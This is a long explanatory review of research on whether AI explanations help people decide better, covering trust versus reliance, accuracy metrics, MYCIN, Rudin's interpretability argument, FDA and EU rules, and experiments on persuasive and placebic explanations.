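# Do AI explanations help people make better decisions? Evidence on accuracy, trust and reliance

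## What an AI explanation is and how its effects are measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Developers use its methods to find faults in a model, and people affected by a decision can use them to contest it. Much of the experimental work studies people who make a decision themselves with advice from an AI system, such as a doctor reading a scan or a lender weighing an application. Designers add explanations in the hope that these people will follow the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

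### One loan application, several explanations

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application for an $18,000 loan over five years. The applicant earns $42,000 a year, has held the same job for six years and missed two card payments last year. An AI system trained on past loans recommends rejection. That recommendation is the advice, and an explanation is whatever the system displays as the reasons for it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) ran a similar experiment in which 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan requests, some with no AI, some with advice alone and the rest with advice plus one style of explanation.

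A feature attribution would show the officer how much each entry in the application counted towards the advice. The size of the loan might count strongly towards rejection, the missed payments somewhat less, and the six years in one job slightly against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two common ways to compute these weights. LIME fits a simple model that approximates how the complicated model behaves on inputs close to the case being explained. Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, estimate what each input adds across many combinations of the other inputs. When the input is text, the weights usually appear as highlighted words.

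A counterfactual explanation would tell the officer what change in the application would have changed the advice, for example that the system would have recommended approval if the applicant had asked for $14,000. This can differ a good deal from an attribution. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) describes attributions as explaining a score and counterfactuals as explaining a decision. In its hiring example, the attribution ranks the programming language Python below other features, but changing those features might still not get the applicant an interview. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) similarly argues that a credit applicant may learn that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal and still lack an explanation of the decision.

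An example-based explanation would show similar past cases, such as four borrowers with comparable incomes and debts, three of whom defaulted. According to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), these are commonly the nearest neighbours, the cases closest to the new one in the model's internal representation. Cau and Spano also tested explanations that state a rule, for instance that the system rejects large loans to anyone who recently missed a payment.

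A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary prose, for example that the amount is high for this income and that two recent missed payments suggest the applicant would struggle with the instalments. Large language models (LLMs) now usually write these, in one of two ways. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) computed SHAP weights for a separate prediction model, then had an LLM turn them into prose, with instructions to supplement the weights and not replace them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), one LLM produced both the advice and the reasons for it. Some designers also structure the prose, for example with the model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958.

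An explanation can be fluent and convincing even when the model reached its recommendation on different grounds. Sun distinguishes plausibility (people find the explanation coherent), utility (it helps them do what they set out to do) and faithfulness (it reports what produced the advice).

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the loan system, and studies usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which experimenters measure by checking whether the person's final decision follows the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI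 Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

People can report similar trust in two interfaces but rely on them differently. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 57 people audited 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Some saw only the system's verdict, some also had a dashboard of explanations, and some could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Average trust ratings were almost identical for the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23). But when participants had started with the right answer and the system then gave a wrong one, dashboard users kept their own answer in 29% of cases on average, compared with 11% for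 chatbot users. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because each group had only about 19 people.

Researchers still collect such ratings widely. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found that 20 also collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness. They argue that these ratings describe how people experience a system and cannot replace evidence of how they use it.

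### Which groups to compare

The standard experiment randomly assigns people to three groups. A no-AI group decides unaided, an advice-only group sees the AI's advice, and an explanation group sees the same advice with an explanation. The no-AI group provides a measure of how well people do by themselves, but comparing it with the explanation group measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between the advice-only group and the explanation group.

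*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used all three groups. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients. People without AI got 46% right, people with advice only 68%, and people with advice and explanations 74%. A study with only the no-AI and explanation groups would have reported a gain of 28 percentage points for explainable AI, but 22 of those came from the advice. The other 6 points come from a comparison with an advice-only group of only 19 people, although the team repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

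In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues had already urged researchers to describe their control conditions more fully. They also wanted evaluations to cover the person and the machine working together, since the performance of either alone doesn't show how well the two will perform together.

### What accuracy hides

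Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments reported accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. Accuracy matters to the bank, but it combines two behaviours, and an explanation can improve one while worsening the other.

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is correct. Let *a* be the agreement rate, the share of cases with correct advice in which the user's final answer follows it. Let *r* be the error-recovery rate, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the user still reaches the right answer. A final decision can be right in only two ways. Either the advice was correct and the user followed it, which happens in a share *p·a* of all cases, or the advice was wrong and the user got to the right answer anyway, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)·*r*. So:

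team accuracy = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

Schoeffer and colleagues state the same identity for yes-or-no decisions, under the names correct adherence and correct overriding.

In an invented example, the loan system is right 80% of the time, and adding an explanation raises *a* from 0.85 to 0.95 but lowers *r* from 0.40 to 0.25. Out of 100 applications, 80 come with correct advice and 20 with wrong advice. Without the explanation, officers decide 68 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 correctly, or 76 in total. With it, they decide 76 of the 80 and 5 of the 20 correctly, or 81 in total. Accuracy rises by five percentage points, but the officers catch five of the system's errors instead of eight.

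The gain exists because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so extra agreement pays more often than it costs. Write the change in accuracy as 0.10*p* − 0.15(1 − *p*) and it comes to zero at *p* = 0.6. The same users with the same two rates would do worse with the explanation if the AI were any weaker than that:

| AI accuracy (*p*) | Team accuracy, advice only | Team accuracy, with explanation | Change in points |
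|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80.5% | 88.0% | +7.5 |
| 0.8 | 76.0% | 81.0% | +5.0 |
| 0.7 | 71.5% | 74.0% | +2.5 |
| 0.6 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 60.0% | −2.5 |

A gain in decision accuracy with one AI may not carry over to a less accurate AI. Accuracy also gives every mistake equal weight, even though a bad loan may cost a bank more than a lost customer.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, with AI advice that was right on exactly 75% of listings. Two of the four groups, of 60 people each, saw a single overall verdict, one with an explanation and one without. Accuracy was 61.8% without the explanation and 63.9% with it. Correct acceptances made up 50.8% of all decisions without it and 53.9% with it, while corrections of AI errors fell from 10.9% to 10.0%. In the formula, *a* rose from 0.68 to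 0.72 and *r* fell from 0.44 to 0.40. The drop in *r* could easily be chance, but the rise in accuracy came entirely from people agreeing more with advice that happened to be right.

For yes-or-no decisions, the sum of *a* and *r* shows whether users can tell good advice from bad. Someone who cannot tell them apart follows both at the same rate, so the sum is 1. Schoeffer and colleagues show that such a person's expected accuracy still rises with every increase in agreement, as long as the AI is right more than half the time, but can never exceed the AI's own. A sum above 1 means that the user can distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. In the invented loan example, the sum falls from 1.25 to 1.20 even as accuracy rises. In the used-car data, it is about 1.12 both with and without the explanation.

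Schoeffer and colleagues construct a more extreme hypothetical. An AI is right 70% of the time, and users who cannot judge its advice follow half of it, so their decisions are 50% accurate. One intervention makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90% and reject only correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, even though users override every error in the first and none in the second.

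*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related distinction between the payoff people lose by following the AI too much or too little overall and the payoff they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad. In a reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people shown heat-map explanations and people told the AI's accuracy had similar losses of the first kind, but those told the accuracy had smaller losses of the second kind.

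The identity also helps explain complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. To beat the AI, the team needs (1 − *p*)·*r* to be larger than *p*·(1 − *a*), which means users must catch more wrong recommendations than they reject correct ones. Without the explanation, the loan officers catch 8 errors and reject 12 correct recommendations, which puts them below the AI's 80%. With it, they catch 5 and reject 4, and reach 81%. If they would score below 81% without the AI, the team has achieved complementary performance while catching fewer errors than it did without the explanation.

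A more accurate AI is harder for its users to outperform. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right 90% of the time, users must follow more than 80% of its advice to have any chance of outperforming it. The used-car participants scored 63.9% with the explanation, well below the AI's 75%. A pooled analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Mishra and colleagues, likewise found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

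### Measures that use the first answer

The agreement and error-recovery rates have a weakness of their own. If the loan officer would have rejected the application anyway, the officer's agreement with the AI reveals nothing about the AI's influence. Schemmer and colleagues get round this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and for a final answer afterwards. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and compute two ratios from the rest:

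- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

Both run from 0 to 1. A user who scores 1 on each accepts every needed correction and never gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

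In their own experiment, 199 people sorted 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with AI advice. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had counted towards it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right for exactly half of them. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% with advice only and 38.9% with the highlighted words, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% with advice only and 69.5% with the highlighted words, a difference easily explained by chance. Trust ratings hardly differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so here too the change in behaviour would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

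Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting reduced underreliance and did not just make people agree with the AI more often in general. That is a fair reading, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest fall in self-reliance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (53.9% and 56.3%), and participants did not reach complementary performance.

Other explanations raise relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger changes. Relative AI reliance was 0.35 with the verdict alone, 0.50 with the dashboard and 0.48 with the chatbot,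 while relative self-reliance was 0.57, 0.29 and 0.11. Accuracy still rose from 62% with the verdict alone to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. The system was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so agreeing with it more often improved accuracy overall, even though participants abandoned correct answers they already had.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice: many real decisions contain no such step, and people may cling to their initial guess. This step may also improve the decisions being measured. Buçinca and colleagues class it as a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice, and cite an experiment in which it raised accuracy. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind, so much of the evidence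 on appropriate reliance comes from people who had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

### Preference ratings and proxy tasks

Experiments with real decisions are slow and expensive, so researchers have often either asked people which explanation they prefer or trust, or set a proxy task in which people use the explanation to predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca and colleagues compared the results of both methods with actual decisions, using the same meal photographs. They tested two styles of explanation. One showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. The AI was simulated and erred on a quarter of the meals, and users could detect errors from the explanations. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a user could notice by comparing the plates.

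In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. Of these, 62% preferred the similar plates and 58% trusted the AI more with them. Their predictions were 64% accurate with either style.

In the decision task, the preference reversed. Of the 65 people who used both styles, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted the AI more with them. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did so 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredient lists, a difference that could be due to chance. Because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two styles, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy and preference would have chosen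 the ingredient lists.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that differences in mental effort caused the reversal. The proxy task requires people to study the explanation, but someone making a real decision can skim it and take the AI's advice. Participants in the proxy task had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, and people making real decisions may have avoided that work by deferring to the AI. The experiments did not test this idea directly, though one accidental result fits it. When 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

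Similar cases do not always help people catch AI errors. In two experiments from 2023 with more than 650 people each, one on handwritten digits and one on the sentiment of reviews, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, found that example-based explanations were the most persuasive style even when the AI was wrong. The warning about ratings seems better supported. Participants in the loan experiment by Cau and Spano found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other styles, yet made more accurate decisions with them. Mueller and colleagues recommended proxy tasks for studying how people think an AI system works, but someone can predict a system's answers well and still not know when to overrule it.

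## The case that explanations protect users

The hope that explanations will let people catch an AI system's mistakes goes back to the early 1970s, when researchers at Stanford began building MYCIN. MYCIN advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It was an expert system, meaning it reasoned with if-then rules that its developers wrote with help from specialists.

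### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that could establish an identity. When a rule depended on a fact it didn't have, it asked the physician, so every question came from a particular rule. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall that one of them, Edward Shortliffe, added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in program code. The team then realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

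One well-known MYCIN rule is roughly that if the infection is a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Suppose MYCIN has established the first two conditions and asks where the bacteria entered. A physician who typed WHY would see this rule, the two established conditions, and the conclusion that the answer could support. Typing WHY again would show the reason for identifying the organism at all, which is to choose drugs that cover it. Typing HOW would show the rules or earlier answers that had led MYCIN to establish that this was a primary infection of the blood. A physician who knew that one of those answers was wrong could see which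 conclusions depended on it.

In a 1973 essay, the medical computing researcher Anthony Gorry asked for a program that could identify the steps and facts in its deduction so that an expert could correct them. MYCIN's developers credit the essay with influencing them.

Unlike many modern explanations, MYCIN's showed the actual rule the program was using, whereas LIME and similar methods only approximate a model's behaviour. But a faithful rule could still be hard to judge. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, gives the example of a rule that recommended two drugs together for a serious *Pseudomonas* infection. The rule didn't explain that the drugs work better in combination, so a physician who didn't already know this had little to check. Designers of later expert systems, including some for auditors, tried to supply such missing support with Toulmin's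 model of argument.

Wallis and Shortliffe list four functions of a good explanation in a consultation system:

1. It lets developers examine the program's reasoning when errors arise during construction.
2. It assures users that the reasoning is logical, which makes them more willing to accept the system.
3. It may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate.
4. It can teach users about areas where their knowledge is weak.

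Only the first is about finding errors, and it concerns the people building the system. The safeguard argument extends it to the physician treating the patient. MYCIN's developers came close to making this argument when they wrote that physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do and so must understand why a program's recommendations are appropriate. But in the same sentence they added that physicians must sometimes be persuaded.

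### The argument in four premises

The argument for explanations as a safeguard can be set out like this:

1. The user answers for the decision. *This is a moral and legal claim.*
2. The user cannot properly check advice that comes without reasons. *This is partly empirical.*
3. When advice is wrong, the reasons for it often expose the fault. *This is empirical.*
4. A user who sees that advice rests on bad grounds will override it. *This is empirical.*

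If all four hold, explaining advice should help users catch errors, so the error-recovery rate should rise without a comparable fall in the agreement rate.

According to this argument, explanations can help even users who are worse than the AI overall, as long as they know something it doesn't. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant missed two card payments because of a bank's computer failure. If the AI recommends rejection without an explanation, the officer can't tell whether this knowledge is relevant. If an explanation shows that the AI would have recommended approval without the missed payments, the officer has a specific reason to disagree.

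A field study of radiologists gives some support to the claim that people struggle to check advice that comes without reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, by Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022), followed three departments of a US hospital that used AI tools for diagnosis. In all three, the tools gave no reasons for their results, which often differed from the radiologists' own opinions. Only one department consistently used the results in its final judgements, and its radiologists did so by working to relate the AI's findings to their own. The lack of reasons made the advice hard to use, but radiologists could still check it. People can also judge advice by the system's track record, without reasons for the individual case.

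*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known example of an explanation exposing a model's fault. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and one learned a readable rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave pneumonia patients with asthma such intensive care that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have put them in danger. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the team decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, that nobody could see.

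This is strong evidence that readable reasons can reveal a dangerous flaw. But researchers found the flaw while studying a model before anyone used it, and they had time to discuss what they saw. A doctor judging one recommendation for one patient lacks those advantages. Many errors also come with reasons that show nothing suspicious. If a borrower with a good record falls ill a year later and defaults, an explanation of the original approval would have looked sensible.

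### How the argument became law

US medical device law uses a version of this argument to decide which software to regulate. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it currently interprets the law in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January.

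The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should show relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. Much of this describes the system in general, but the FDA adds that seeing how the logic applied to the particular patient will help.

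The agency also recognises that information alone may not be enough. It warns that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, gets worse when people must act urgently. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the criterion, however good its explanations are. The agency also advises developers to avoid information overload and says that some may need to run usability tests.

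None of this creates a general duty to explain. A company whose software fails the criterion can still sell it as a medical device under FDA oversight. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, whatever explanation it provides.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing duties. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in credit and recruitment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, given the interpretation tools available, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require an explanation with every recommendation, and a provider might satisfy parts of it through training or good documentation.

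Article 86 of the same Act gives people the right to demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that consumers cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without such an explanation.

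The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reached a similar position under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025) held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that made clear which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

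The words "actually applied" suggest that explanations must be faithful, since a customer could not work out what to contest from a plausible account of some other procedure. The ruling and Article 86 also shift the task of catching mistakes from the user to the person affected, who has a strong motive to look for them and often knows the facts of the case better than anyone at the company.

Not all of these duties apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

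| Rule | Whom it is meant to help | What it should let them do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Health professionals | Review the basis of a recommendation | Applies now, as a condition for exemption from device regulation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing high-risk systems | Interpret and override the output | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices |
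| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Obtain an explanation of it | Applies from 2 August 2026 on its wording, but its present reach is unclear |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | People subject to automated decisions | Understand and challenge the decision | Applies now |

Article 86's status is uncertain because Article 113, as amended, delays the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk but leaves Article 86 on its original date. A rejected borrower can argue that the right already applies, while the lender can reply that the rules making its system high-risk do not yet apply. Some systems may remain outside the Act even after the new dates. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

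### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians have long said they want explanations. When MYCIN's developers surveyed 200 physicians, they ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want* (2019). The clinicians wanted to know which patient features had driven a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The first use closely fits the argument that explanations protect users, but an explanation could help justify a decision without ever exposing an error.

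In *Solving the Explainable AI Conundrum* (2023), Nadine Bienefeld and colleagues studied 112 people involved in designing a system for intensive care. Developers wanted to make the model interpretable and looked to the data for the truth, while clinicians focused on the patient and wanted to know whether the output was clinically plausible. A list of feature weights could therefore satisfy the developers but leave a doctor unsure whether the advice suited the patient.

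Some clinicians manage without much explanation of the model. For *Human–Machine Teaming Is Key to AI Adoption* (2022), Katharine Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians who were using a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. These clinicians had come to trust the system through experience with it, endorsement by experts and evidence that it worked, without a deep understanding of machine learning.

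These interviews are useful for deciding what to build, but they cannot show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people making real decisions preferred the explanation that made them worse at recovering from the AI's errors.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts the aim of the safeguard argument but thinks most explainable AI is the wrong way to achieve it. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is about using a second method to explain a black box, a model too complicated or secret for people to follow.

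Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model. If it always matched the model's calculations, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and users can't easily tell which cases those are. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. In Rudin's example of an image classifier, the regions highlighted to explain why a photograph shows a husky look almost the same as those highlighted to explain why it might show a flute. The highlights show which parts of the image the model used, but not how it used them.

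Rudin would instead use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards that add up points. She argues that, for tables of meaningful variables, these models are often just as accurate as complex ones or only slightly less so, particularly once developers have used what they learn from a readable model to improve their data. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County in Florida, a few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

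Rudin makes a good argument against adding an unreliable explanation to an unnecessary black box. It applies well to loan applications, which consist of the kind of data she has in mind. It is less useful for advice from LLMs, because no scorecard can do what an LLM does. It also doesn't show whether a person looking at a readable model will notice when the model is wrong.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested that in a series of preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, published in 2021 as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In the main design, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the weights, so they could follow the whole calculation, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either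 two features or eight, but the researchers chose versions whose predictions were nearly identical. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them. The results for unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, were more damaging to the case for explanations. The model priced these apartments far too high because it gave so much weight to each bathroom, and participants who could see the weights were worse at correcting these large errors than participants who saw only the price.

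Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations doesn't explain this result, because the weights were the model itself and so described it accurately. The researchers suspect information overload, since people busy with the arithmetic may have paid less attention to the apartment's unusual features. A follow-up experiment fits that suspicion, as a message pointing out those features helped participants correct the model.

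The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of property and little at stake. An estate agent who had used the same model for years might know to distrust it about bathrooms, and a developer inspecting the weights might have caught the problem before anyone relied on the model, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma. But being able to see the model's reasons did not ensure that first-time users noticed when those reasons were bad.

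## The case that explanations mainly persuade

In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its large errors, and information overload may be the reason. A more general possibility is that reasons make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right.

If explanations mainly persuade, they should raise the agreement rate and lower the error-recovery rate by a similar amount, leaving users no better at telling good advice from bad.

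### Explaining a claim makes it seem likelier

In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The researchers then told them the event was hypothetical. People who had explained an event still thought it was more likely than people who hadn't.

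Psychologists call this the explanation effect. Derek Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, suggests that when people explain why something might be true, they temporarily assume that it is, interpret the evidence on that assumption and find alternatives harder to think of. A loan officer who reads why an applicant would struggle with the instalments may picture the default, notice two missed payments and overlook six years in the same job.

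The people in Ross's experiment made up their own explanations, whereas users of an AI system read explanations supplied to them. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Richard Ye and Paul Johnson studied supplied explanations by having 20 auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and explanations that justified a conclusion worked better than a trace of the program's steps. The experiment shows that supplied reasons can persuade professionals, but not that they persuade professionals of false conclusions. It measured acceptance, and an auditor ought to accept a sound conclusion more readily after reading good grounds for it.

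### Reasons with no content

An explanation may also persuade users simply by being there. A system that gives reasons looks competent, and users can form that impression without examining the reasons.

The idea owes much to a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library's copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. With 20 pages to copy, giving that reason no longer helped.

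In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilograms and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used personal details to calculate calories and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

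| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The ratings are striking, but the meal choices are weaker evidence. With groups this small, a gap of four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content, since one promised that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have influenced them more than the appearance of a reason. The salad was neither a right nor a wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show that empty reasons lead people to make mistakes.

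Poor explanations can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. The study tested bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the system works. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none.

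Langer's result for the longer copying job is a reason for caution about applying these findings to medicine or lending. People may examine reasons more closely, and accept fewer empty ones, when more depends on the decision. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk task and suggested testing high-risk decisions next.

### How long people look

If people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, they have little need to read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that participants would study them. They found that some participants read little of them, so they analysed people's attention instead.

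Participants saw a university student's grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Each person judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw feature attributions, shown as highlights on the student's data, a bar chart or written text. The analysis covers 283 people.

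In the second round of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the AI and the data. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before giving their final answer.

The 87% figure probably makes people look more careless than they were. The researchers put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so nobody had much reason to read on. People spent nearly twice as long on the AI's suggestion when it contradicted them. Their accuracy also rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the AI.

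People sensibly look longer at explanations when they disagree with the AI, but they skim them when they agree. So they are likely to miss a mistake that they and the AI both make, even though the explanation might be the only warning of it.

The format of the explanation also mattered. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people spent 1.9 times as long when they saw highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text. The slower formats were also more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds that the person switched were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, although the plausible range runs from about 2 to 22. Highlights had no clear effect, even though they contained the same information, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people.

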